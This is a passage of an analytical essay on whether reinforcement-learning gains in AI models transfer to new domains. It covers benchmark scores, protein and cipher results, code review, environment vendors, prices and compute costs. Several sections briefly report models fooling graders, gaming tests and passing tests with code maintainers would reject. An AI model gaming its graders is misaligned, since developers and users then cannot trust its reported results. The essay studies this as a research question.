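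Kaplan compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The table shows Kaplan's figures, which Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, beside Epoch AI's own published scores.

| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of ECI | Epoch AI's ECI |
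|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.90 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 0.88 | 137 | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 0.90 | 149 | 147.1 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's version and 18 points higher on Epoch's. The best score among models that don't reason at length before answering rose by about 6 points a year, so even the smaller gap equals three years of progress at that rate. OpenAI made that gain in 11 months with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had clearly better pretraining than o3 but scored about 10 points lower.

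Measured by loss on code, better pretraining therefore explains very little of the gap. However, two base models could predict code equally well but differ in their knowledge of medicine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also notes that OpenAI's sample was small. The choice of code probably matters less than it seems, because Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that open models' losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text correlated strongly.

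RL was not the only thing that changed after pretraining, though. Unlike GPT-4o, o3 writes out long reasoning before it answers, and it may have had better midtraining and fine-tuning data as well. Several other entries in Epoch's table help to narrow down the cause:

- OpenAI updated GPT-4o twice in 2024, and the last version scored 129.4, only 0.6 points above the first. Six months of routine post-training did almost nothing for the score.
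- DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model and trained R1 mainly with RL to reason at length. R1 scored 139.7 and V3 scored 133.1.
- In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B, one that answers directly and one that thinks first. The thinking version scored 144.8 and the direct one 139.0.
- o1 and o3 both reason at length, and o3 scored 4.4 points higher (6.5 on Anthropic's version).

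The last gap is the one most likely to reflect additional RL on a model that already knew how to reason, although o3 may also think for longer. Ivanov's main result suggests that such gains are common. For 19 open reasoning models, Ivanov fitted the ECI score as a linear function of the base model's loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the pace of the best open models overall. At that rate, 11 months would account for about 6 of the 18 to 22 points between GPT-4o and o3. The remaining 12 to 16 points, which would come from the one-time switch to long reasoning, are close to the observed gain from GPT-4o to o1.

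This is only a consistency check, since the rate comes from other companies' models and includes gains from imitating stronger models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap to RL. That seems right if the long reasoning that RL taught counts as part of its effect. It is unknown how much of the gap would remain if both models had to answer at the same length.

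None of this establishes transfer, because a 22-point gain could come from direct training alone if the index mostly tests what o3 practised. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives reason to worry about this. It examined four measures of progress and found that three sped up when reasoning models arrived: an index of mathematics tests, the length of software tasks that models can complete, and the ECI. All three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, which developers have deliberately targeted and which programs can grade.

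Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual datasets, with five attempts and no outside tools. RL on code should help with this task if it transfers well to related kinds of programming. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a moderate speed-up. Steady progress is also consistent with some transfer, though no more than earlier methods produced.

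### Protein design

More recent models have succeeded at work that seems far from mathematics and ordinary programming. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, OpenAI (2026) tested whether its general-purpose models could design proteins that bind to chosen target molecules, a task usually done by specialised biology models. GPT-6.2 used reasoning and code, and laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026), which summarises a report in Nature.

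A laboratory result is valuable here because the model couldn't have memorised it. The proteins were new, and no one knew whether they would bind until someone made them. However, the 11% was achieved by a combined system, since specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. A fair test of GPT-6.2's contribution would be to run the same tools with an older general model or a simple script in its place.

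It is also quite likely that GPT-6.2 was trained on related tasks. Programs that predict protein structures can score a proposed design without a laboratory, so a developer could use them as graders for RL. OpenAI had also worked on proteins before, and in 2025 it described GPT-4b micro, a protein-engineering model it had developed with the start-up Retro Biosciences. If GPT-6.2 practised protein design in a simulated environment, the laboratory success shows transfer from a computed score to real molecules, which is useful but much narrower than transfer from mathematics to biology.

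If the model had no such practice, its general skills at coding, reading papers and operating unfamiliar tools were enough to direct a specialist workflow. That would be a commercially important kind of transfer to a new subject. The published result doesn't show whether the model had such practice.

### Historical ciphers

AFP (2026) reports in *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* that people used general-purpose models to solve dozens of historical ciphers in autumn 2026. The engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had solved most of them since mid-September.

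These cases largely rule out memorised answers, since nobody had published the solutions, but the models may still have trained on the same kind of problem. Cipher environments are easy to build, because a program can encrypt any text under a random key and reward a model for recovering the text. OpenAI used a small cipher puzzle to demonstrate o1's reasoning in 2024. GPT-6's training mix very likely included some ciphers.

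Ciphers also resemble the usual RL tasks in that the solver can check an answer without help. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out in the 1940s how much text it takes before only one key produces a sensible message. For a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, there are 26! possible keys, and English carries about 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter. The required length is roughly

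$$\frac{\log_2 26!}{3.2} = \frac{88.4}{3.2} \approx 28 \text{ letters}$$

Beyond that length, a key that yields fluent text is almost certainly right. Historical systems often have much larger keys and need longer texts, but the same principle applies. A model can try one idea after another and check whether each one works, a habit that RL with verifiable rewards strengthens.

Real letters are still messier than generated puzzles. Clerks made mistakes, spelling varied, and some symbols stood for whole names or for nothing. Deciphering them takes knowledge of history and old languages as well as systematic search. Most likely, models practised on clean ciphers and learned the rest from pretraining. In the opening section's table of degrees, this would count as transfer to harder problems or new task types, and it is weaker evidence of transfer to new subjects than it first appears.

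The number of successes also reflects how much attention the ciphers received. Many old ciphers had probably gone unsolved because few people had tried them, and once the news spread, users had a reason to try them all. The list does not show how often attempts failed.

### Why the 2026 proofs say less about transfer

The most impressive results of 2026 are in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In October, for example, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. The refutation came with a proof checked by the program Lean, and researchers posted simpler versions within days (Fortnow, 2026, *The Exponential Time Refutation*).

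Mathematics is also among the subjects that developers train on most. Proof checkers can grade an argument line by line, competition problems range widely in difficulty, and pretraining covers the field well. An open problem is new by definition, so solving one shows that training can enable a system to solve problems far harder than those it practised on. This settles the second row of the table but offers little evidence for the lower rows, because a system that had learned only to prove theorems could have produced the same proof.

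The proofs are relevant to the dispute about sharpening. A base model given 256 attempts at the Exponential Time Hypothesis would surely have failed every time. But as with the 40-step task earlier, RL could have made the proof possible by making each of very many steps reliable, without teaching any individual step. We can't tell from the final result whether RL did this or taught the model a new ability.

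### Easy questions and unreliable answers

If RL built broad competence, models that solve open problems should also be reliable on simple ones. Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. They built the questions from ones that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent answers across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the average fell to 86%.

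On 544 questions, 97% accuracy means about 16 errors in a single try, while 86% consistency leaves about 76 questions that a model can't be relied on to get right. The model must therefore miss different questions on different tries. If it always missed the same 16, its consistency would also be 97%.

The drop sounds worse than it is. Anyone who is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will be right five times in a row with probability

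$$0.97^5 \approx 0.86$$

A small error rate and several chances to make a mistake are therefore enough to produce an 11-point fall, even without any special weakness with reworded questions. A small error rate is still a serious problem for an agent that takes hundreds of steps, and ordinary benchmarks don't show it because they report one try at each question.

We can learn more about transfer from the type of error. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped with these far less than with text. Thinking longer is the most general habit that RL teaches, but it helps less when a model misreads a picture, because the model then reasons from the wrong facts. This fits the earlier finding that training tasks interfere with one another far more in images than in text. Perception may need its own training, whether in pretraining or in RL.

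The exam shows that models still make such errors even when their average scores are near the maximum. It can't be used to estimate how often the errors come up in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had got wrong.

### Code that passes the tests

RL on code usually grades a program by running automated tests, which check only part of what a software project needs. Maintainers also want changes that others can read, follow the project's conventions, and include documentation and new tests.

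METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared automated tests with human review in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from open-source projects. It passed the projects' own tests on 38% of them, but METR's reviewers judged that none of its changes could be added to the projects without further work. The gap is striking, though the sample is small.

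METR followed this with *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), in which project maintainers reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real software bugs. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for how often they reject good human fixes. At that rate, they would accept about 35% of the attempts of an agent that scored 70% on the benchmark.

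One simple explanation is that RL taught the models to pass tests but only partly improved the other qualities of good code. This would be weak transfer from checkable work to work that requires judgement, even within programming, the subject developers train hardest. But the results may understate what the agents can do, because human programmers revise their work after a reviewer's comments and the agents could not. Some of the faults, such as missing documentation, might disappear with one extra line of instruction. The agents also date from 2025 or earlier, and the gap may have narrowed since.

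### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads the company Safe Superintelligence, gave the best-known explanation for such gaps. In a November 2025 podcast interview, Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests while their economic impact lagged far behind. He described how a model could pass a difficult evaluation but then, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, and when told about the second, bring back the first.

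Sutskever's main explanation is that pretraining uses all the available text, but RL requires teams to choose which environments to build. Teams that want good results on release day take inspiration from the public tests. Patel summarised this as the researchers doing the real reward hacking. If the models also generalise poorly, Sutskever argues, test scores will rise much faster than usefulness.

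Sutskever illustrated this with two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate more.

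Patel objected that pretraining might itself be a kind of 10,000-hour practice, spread over everything. Sutskever replied that pretraining's strengths are the volume and natural breadth of its data, and that it is very hard to tell how a model relies on that data. Neither defined what the second student has instead of practice, beyond the phrase "the 'it' factor", so the analogy describes poor generalisation more than it explains it.

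Results published since then support part of the account. Epoch AI found the acceleration in areas that developers had targeted with RL but not on WeirdML, where its evidence is thin. METR's maintainers rejected much of the code that had passed tests. During a long training run by Yue and colleagues, transfer fell from a ratio of 0.92 to 0.20. This looks like a small-scale version of the first student's later hours, when more practice improves little except performance on the practised problems.

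The proofs of 2026 fit the analogy badly. Models that had practised on competition mathematics went on to do research mathematics, the career in which the first student was expected to do poorly. Developers may have added research-style problems to the training in the meantime. The analogy could then still hold, but it would give less reason for pessimism, because the remedy for narrow practice would be more varied practice, which developers know how to supply. Patel suggested this remedy in the interview, as well as the alternative of finding a method that learns more from each environment.

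If GPT-6 was not trained for protein design or ciphers, its successes there are evidence that it generalises better than Sutskever believed. Otherwise, they are further examples of abilities acquired one environment at a time. Better pretraining could also have produced both successes, in which case they would be little evidence about RL. As long as the training tasks stay secret, someone who thinks models generalise poorly can explain away almost any success by supposing that a suitable environment existed.

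### What a clean test would need

A test that could settle whether training transfers to unseen tasks needs a list of the domains a developer used in training and a family of tasks it left out. The list has to cover midtraining and supervised fine-tuning as well as RL, because a model can pick up a skill from a few thousand recorded examples. It needn't include the tasks themselves, since a description such as "repairing faults in Python projects, graded by tests" would let outsiders judge how different a new task is from the training tasks. Developers may still resist, since Pachocki writes that even publishing loss figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

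The developer would then train two versions from the same starting model, one on every family of tasks and one on every family except, say, protein design. The second version should get extra tasks from the other families, so that both receive the same amount of training. Both should also have the same tools and the same limit on the length of their answers. With $S$ for scores on new protein-design tasks, the share of the gain that transfer can replace is

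$$\frac{S_{\text{left out}} - S_{\text{before RL}}}{S_{\text{included}} - S_{\text{before RL}}}$$

Suppose the model solves 20% of these tasks before RL, 35% after RL without the protein-design family and 60% after RL with it. The share is then 15/40, or 0.375, so the model would have made a little over a third of the improvement without any protein-design environment. A share near 1 would mean that the environment added almost nothing and the money spent building it was wasted.

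Repeating a full training run for each family would be expensive for frontier models. Developers that train separate RL copies and merge them, as the K2 Team did, could hold out a family much more cheaply by leaving its copy out of the merge, as long as later fine-tuning also omits that family. An outside group should choose the family, ideally at random from the list, because a developer could pick one that closely resembles another family still in the training mix.

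Outsiders can run a weaker version of this test without the developer's cooperation. They write two matched sets of tasks, publish one and keep the other secret. If later models improve much more on the published set, developers have probably trained on it or on close copies. If both sets improve equally, the cause could be transfer or training on an environment that covers the whole task family, and outsiders would need the developer's list of training environments to tell which.

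## What graded environments cost to build and use

Developers pay to build an environment and then to run a model in it many thousands of times, and running the model often costs more than building the environment. If training transferred well, a developer could avoid much of this spending each time it wanted a model to do a new kind of work.

### Who builds environments

Small specialist firms supply many of the environments. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 new companies selling them, most with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Older data suppliers such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments too. A founder told Barber and Denain that the main advantage of these older suppliers is that they can staff a large project faster than a developer could hire.

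Developers also build environments themselves, which avoids paying a vendor's profit margin and keeps their training priorities private. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen vendors, partly to push prices down through competition. They think OpenAI spends more in total, uses fewer vendors, and is building its own team to replace some of them.

### Turning real work into tasks

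The cheapest realistic tasks come from work that programmers have already done. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks, is built from old bug fixes. Its pipeline starts with 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and keeps those that were accepted, describe the problem properly and include tests. A language model then works out how to install each project, and the pipeline runs the tests before and after the original fix. It keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the fix, all the failing tests pass after it, and nothing that worked before breaks. This leaves 21,336 tasks, or 4.7% of the original pull requests.

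A second method, SWE-smith, plants bugs in working code and keeps each bug that breaks at least one existing test. This produces more tasks from the same projects, though the bugs may be less realistic. Both methods need code with good tests. Kourabi and Patel believe buyers have acquired defunct start-ups just to get another private code repository.

Environments for office work take more building because agents can't practise on a company's live accounts. Engineers write a working copy of a program such as Slack or Salesforce and fill it with invented data. Professionals then write the tasks and the rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring an attempt. Mercor bought the start-up Deeptune in July 2026 to combine the two jobs, according to *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026). Mercor's network of experts writes the tasks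 and rubrics, and Deeptune builds the applications.

Vendors choose which environments to build partly by looking for tasks that models fail. Halluminate, a nine-person company that makes environments for financial work, tested seven frontier models on 88 tasks from a simulated company acquisition. The best model averaged 51% (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). One task asked the agent to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes, while the terms of the deal kept changing. Agents left out required changes or relied on outdated instructions. Halluminate turns failures like these into training environments.

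### Checking graders and setting difficulty

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality. Graders rarely work the first time, so the builder has to run models on the task, look for high scores they didn't earn, fix the grader and try again. Plato, a start-up that pays professionals to recreate their jobs as simulations, also scores how the agent reached its result, including whether it followed the rules. The company told Stanciuc (2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*) that this stops agents from gaming the test.

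Hard tasks need more accurate graders than easy ones. Suppose a model solves a task 2% of the time, and the grader wrongly passes 2% of its failures. Because failures are so common, about half of the rewarded attempts are false successes, and training reinforces them as strongly as the real ones. If the model solved the task half the time, only about 2% of the attempts rewarded by the same grader would be false successes.

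Yet developers want hard tasks. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees set the model's minimum success rate at around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task the model never solves may be impossible, so one founder would trust such a task only after a second person had solved it without seeing the answer.

At the other end, developers may drop a task once the model succeeds in about 70% of attempts, because the model has little left to learn from it and the computing can go to a harder task. A lack of training signal can't be the reason, since by the formula in the opening section, a group of attempts with a 70% success rate produces an update more than three times as strong as a group with a 2% success rate.

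Environments have to be replaced once they become too easy for new models. Jerry Wu, Halluminate's chief executive, estimates that their complexity has to double every six to eight months to keep challenging frontier models. At that rate, environments would need to be 8 to 16 times as complex after two years. Wu's company sells environments, so he isn't a neutral source, but models are improving so quickly that some increase in complexity is inevitable.

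Quality control limits output more than finding experts does. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. Another said this was what held back the company's revenue. Managers have to make sure, for example, that contractors don't hand their work to a language model. A researcher at an AI developer complained that many vendors use AI to copy websites, producing buggy copies that are useless for training.

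### Prices

Barber and Denain collected these prices in January 2026. The figure for websites comes from Kourabi and Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis.

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, and rarely $20,000 |
| Replica of a website | About $20,000 |
| Replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with a developer | Often six to seven figures per quarter |
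| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

The price range for one task, $200 to $2,000, pays for 2 to 20 hours of work at $100 an hour, before the vendor takes its share. The cost of a replica can be spread over hundreds of tasks. A $300,000 copy of Slack with 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each, and a $20,000 website with 200 tasks adds $100. Developers also reuse replicas for later models. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of websites. At $20,000 each, 500 would cost about $10 million.

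The premium for exclusive rights makes sense if a vendor could otherwise sell the same task to four or five developers. There are about that many large buyers. Halluminate counts four of the five top closed-model developers in the United States as customers.

These prices are rough because they come from a few people in a secretive market. They also date from January, and both the tasks and the market have grown since.

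### Spending in 2026

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. No developer has published its actual spending, so the best later evidence comes from vendors.

Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of another report by The Information. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, which suggests that most of the price of expert-written tasks is for the experts' time. But the revenue covers all of Mercor's training and evaluation services, of which environments are only one.

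Smaller vendors report fast growth in run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year). Halluminate told Shao that its run rate was in the mid-eight figures, or several million dollars per employee. OOAK, which sells real company records for training agents, says its run rate has passed $100 million (Dina, 2026, *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate*). In October, the training company micro1 said it would spend $1 billion on company data to build practice environments.

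Investors expect the market to keep growing. Mercor raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Snorkel AI, which supplies training data, raised $350 million in September at a valuation of $3.5 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*). A Chinese supplier reached a valuation of $1 billion with only $30 million in orders, according to the headline of Osawa's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*. Valuations like this one are mostly bets on future orders and are weak evidence of what developers pay now.

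These costs are small compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. According to its filing to go public, Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing, presumably over many years (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

### The compute behind each task

The start-up Mechanize has published the best-known estimate of what it costs to train on one task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, start from the length of an attempt. They put the average for frontier tasks in August 2025 at about 100,000 tokens and expected it to grow fivefold within a year. To price the tokens they use what xAI charged customers for output from Grok 4, $15 per million, because computing that trains a model can't serve paying customers at the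 same time. With 64 attempts per task, one training run costs

$$\frac{500{,}000 \times 15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 = 480 \text{ dollars per task}$$

They assume that a developer uses each task in five runs, counting both research and final training, which brings the total to $2,400.

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research made a looser estimate in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He guesses that a long attempt at a hard software task costs between $0.10 and $1, and that a developer might make 100 to 1,000 attempts at each task. This gives $10 to $1,000 per task, which seems far below $2,400.

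Most of the gap disappears when both estimates cover the same number of runs. Greenblatt's figure appears to be for a single run, since he mentions reuse across runs separately. The last column of the table below uses Mechanize's figure of five runs for both estimates.

| Estimate | Attempts per run | Cost per attempt | Cost per run | Cost over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanize, tasks of August 2025 | 64 | $1.50 | $96 | $480 |
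| Mechanize, forecast for a year later | 64 | $7.50 | $480 | $2,400 |
| Greenblatt, low end | 100 | $0.10 | $10 | $50 |
| Greenblatt, high end | 1,000 | $1.00 | $1,000 | $5,000 |

On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of Greenblatt's range is $100 per run, almost the same as Mechanize's $96 for the tasks of August 2025. The remaining difference comes mostly from Mechanize's forecast that attempts would become five times as long.

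Mechanize's estimate probably uses too high a price per token. Customer prices include profit, and much of the text in an attempt is returned by tools. Text the model only reads usually costs less than text it writes. But the estimate also leaves out the computing needed to update the model's parameters after the attempts.

By the end of its training, the K2 Team's tool-use model made 128 attempts on each pass through a task, using about 18,300 tokens per attempt. Even at Grok 4's customer price, those 128 attempts would cost only about $35. The $2,400 figure is therefore plausible for long agent tasks on a frontier model but much too high for many other kinds of RL.

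### When cheap tasks waste compute

Erdil and colleagues argue from their estimate that developers should pay more for tasks. If training on a task costs $2,400, paying only $100 for the task makes little sense, because a poor task also wastes the computing. Task quality and computing are economic complements, so spending more on one makes the other more valuable.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all $100 tasks are good enough to train on, compared with 90% of $1,000 tasks. The table shows the total cost of building and training divided by the share of useful tasks.

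| Compute per task | Cost per useful task, at $100 each | Cost per useful task, at $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $300 | $1,167 |
| $1,025 | $2,250 | $2,250 |
| $2,400 | $5,000 | $3,778 |

Even though half of the cheap tasks are useless, they are a better value than the expensive ones unless computing costs more than about $1,025 per task.

The best ratio depends on how quickly quality improves with spending. Let $d$ be the cost of building a task and $c$ the cost of training on it, and suppose the task's usefulness grows in proportion to $d^a$. A developer then gets the most usefulness for its money when

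$$\frac{d}{c} = \frac{a}{1-a}$$

Paying $100 for a task that needs $2,400 of computing is right only if each doubling of the price makes the task about 3% more useful. If each doubling makes it 7% more useful, the developer should spend about a tenth as much on the task as on computing, and at 41% it should spend equal amounts. Greenblatt suggests that the two costs could reasonably be within the same order of magnitude, which is consistent with a gain of about 7% or more per doubling. Neither Greenblatt nor Mechanize measures how usefulness depends on price, so nobody outside the developers knows the right ratio.

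Mechanize also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells software engineering environments. Its essay ends by advertising jobs for engineers to build them. The essay's argument for balancing spending between complements is sound, but using $100 as the cheap alternative makes the case look stronger than using, say, $500 would.

Developers can also avoid some of the waste, without paying more, by starting with eight trial attempts. At $7.50 each, these cost $60, and if all eight fail, the developer can set the task aside before spending the full $480. This screens out many impossible tasks, but also some hard ones that would have become learnable. It doesn't detect a grader that the model can fool, because a mix of false successes and failures looks the same as the results from a task of the right difficulty.

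Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task and move away from cheaply generated ones. By January 2026, the usual price had reached only the bottom of that range. Cheaply generated tasks also remained useful. According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub. Some of the agent experiments described earlier improved models with environments that other models had written.

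Computing costs also limit how many cheap tasks a developer can use. Greenblatt calculates how many environments $1 billion would buy at different prices. The last column adds the cost of training on them, using Mechanize's figure of $2,400 per environment.

| Price per environment | Number that $1 billion buys | Cost of training on all of them |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 million | $24 billion |
| $1,000 | 1 million | $2.4 billion |
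| $10,000 | 100,000 | $240 million |

Training on 10 million cheap environments would take more computing than OpenAI is projected to use for research in 2026. Builders often produce many similar environments at once, so a low price per environment can still pay for careful work on the batch. But a batch may add little variety, and variety mattered more than quantity in several of the agent experiments.

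### What more RL compute buys

More training may not be worth the money, even when the tasks are good. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argued in October 2025 that the returns are poor. His argument rests largely on a chart that OpenAI published with o1. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises the argument and responds to it.

The chart shows scores on the AIME mathematics competition. When OpenAI gave the model 100 times as much computing to think with, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much computing for RL, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. Gains of this kind are logarithmic, meaning that each tenfold increase in computing adds roughly the same number of points. Rounding the slopes gives

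$$\text{score} \approx \text{constant} + 30\log_{10}(\text{thinking compute}) + 15\log_{10}(\text{RL compute})$$

Ten times more RL adds 15 points, as does about 3.2 times (the square root of 10) more thinking. Going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take about 10,000 times more training. Ord found roughly the same trade-off between RL and thinking when comparing o1 with o3 and o3 with GPT-5, assuming each used about ten times as much RL as the one before.

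Ord also separates two effects of RL. RL makes answers of a given length somewhat better, and it lets the model make good use of much longer reasoning. Longer reasoning brought most of the improvement in the first reasoning models, and it is also the effect of RL that carries over most widely to other tasks. Training is a one-time expense, but the developer pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model.

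Gains from scaling up RL were cheap at first because developers had done so little RL. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total training cost by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought developers were close to that point in late 2025.

More RL can be worth buying for a heavily used model even when the returns are poor. By Ord's exchange rate, ten times more RL improves a model about as much as letting it think 3.2 times as long. The extra RL adds nine times the current RL bill, while the longer thinking adds 2.2 times the bill for running the model. More RL is therefore cheaper once the lifetime cost of running the model exceeds about four times its current RL bill. This assumes that the extra training doesn't make the model think longer too, and it leaves out the cost of environments.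 Ten times more training needs ten times as many tasks or more passes through the same ones, and transfer fell sharply when Yue and colleagues repeated their mathematics problems about 29 times.

### Falling costs and thin data

Epoch AI agrees that when a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, more thinking is often more efficient than more RL. It also accepts that RL makes harder tasks possible largely through longer outputs. But it disputes that the added expense of those outputs lasts. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million to match that score. Because GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, the price of reaching the score fell by less than the token count did. It fell by a factor of about three in eight months, which is a factor of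 about five per year.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of having a model do a given job generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. The real saving may be smaller, because Epoch AI measures the trend with benchmarks, and small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work. The newest abilities will also stay expensive, because the price of an ability falls only after a model has reached it.

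The evidence for Ord's exchange rate is weaker. OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's horizontal axes, and the slopes are based on only a handful of points. Epoch AI notes that in a separate study of RL at much smaller scale, a better algorithm produced more than twice the slope of GRPO. If the RL slope in Ord's chart doubled, ten times more RL would improve performance as much as ten times more thinking, rather than three times more. Better and more varied environments could also steepen the slope, which is another reason the value of compute depends on task quality.

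The data are also old, covering models up to GPT-5, and Ord wrote when gains from pretraining seemed to have stalled. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, so developers no longer depend on RL and longer thinking alone. Logarithmic returns are still a reasonable working assumption, but the exact exchange rate isn't reliable enough to budget with.

### What transfer would save

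Suppose a developer wants its model to do a new kind of office work. The developer needs a $300,000 software replica, 500 training tasks and 100 test tasks at $1,000 each, and $2,400 of computing for each training task. If training transferred fully, the model could already do the work after training on other tasks.

| Cost | No transfer | Full transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Software replica | $300,000 | $300,000 |
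| Training tasks | $500,000 | 0 |
| Training compute | $1,200,000 | 0 |
| Test tasks | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $2,100,000 | $400,000 |

Full transfer would cut the bill by about 80%. The developer would still need the replica and the test tasks, because it can't know that the model's skills have transferred until it tests them. Partial transfer would save some of the training costs. The cost of covering a whole economy also depends on the number of occupations, and Foody notes that each of the more than 800 in the United States includes work on which nobody has yet evaluated models.

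Some costs remain because some of the information a model needs exists only within a particular company. Foody distinguishes knowing how to do a task from knowing how one company does it, with its own systems, policies and standards. Training elsewhere can teach a model how refunds work in general, but not which refunds a particular shop allows. The agent can read the shop's policy on the job if it's written down, but if only employees know it, someone has to record it first.

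Developers may also want to train a model on a task it can already do, to make the task cheaper to run. The spreadsheet training by Chi and colleagues, for example, shortened the average response by about 5,000 tokens, which saves 7.5 cents per use at $15 per million tokens. Recovering the $1.7 million of training costs in the table would take about 23 million uses, which is a lot for a specialised task but not for a common one.

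## What AI developers say and what their purchases suggest

Developers could settle much of the dispute about transfer because they know what they trained their models on. Few publish the details, so outsiders have to rely on what executives say and what companies buy. Both are weaker evidence than an experiment. Executives have seen private results, but they also want to persuade investors and recruits, and outsiders can't check their claims. Purchases are harder to fake, but a purchase alone doesn't show why the company made it.

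### Patel's inference from purchases

The best-known argument from spending comes from Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutskever (and not the Patel of Kourabi and Patel). In December 2025 Patel set it out in an essay, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

1. People don't rehearse every program they might ever need. They learn programs on the job.
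2. If models could soon do the same, there would be no point in teaching them particular programs in advance.
3. Developers pay for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel.
4. So developers must expect their models to stay poor at generalising and at learning on the job.

Patel also makes a version of this argument for people who expect AI to automate AI research soon. An automated researcher doesn't need to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides. A developer that expected to have such a researcher soon, and expected it to work out how models can learn on the job, wouldn't bother training models to make slides.

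The second step is the weak one, because teaching a skill once can be cheaper than having every copy of the model learn it again. Suppose a model that learns well on the job needs 200,000 extra tokens to get used to an office program. At $15 per million tokens, this costs $3 per deployment, or $3 million over a million deployments. In the previous section's example, teaching a model a new kind of office work cost $2.1 million with no transfer. A developer could therefore sensibly buy the environment even if its model could learn the program on the job.

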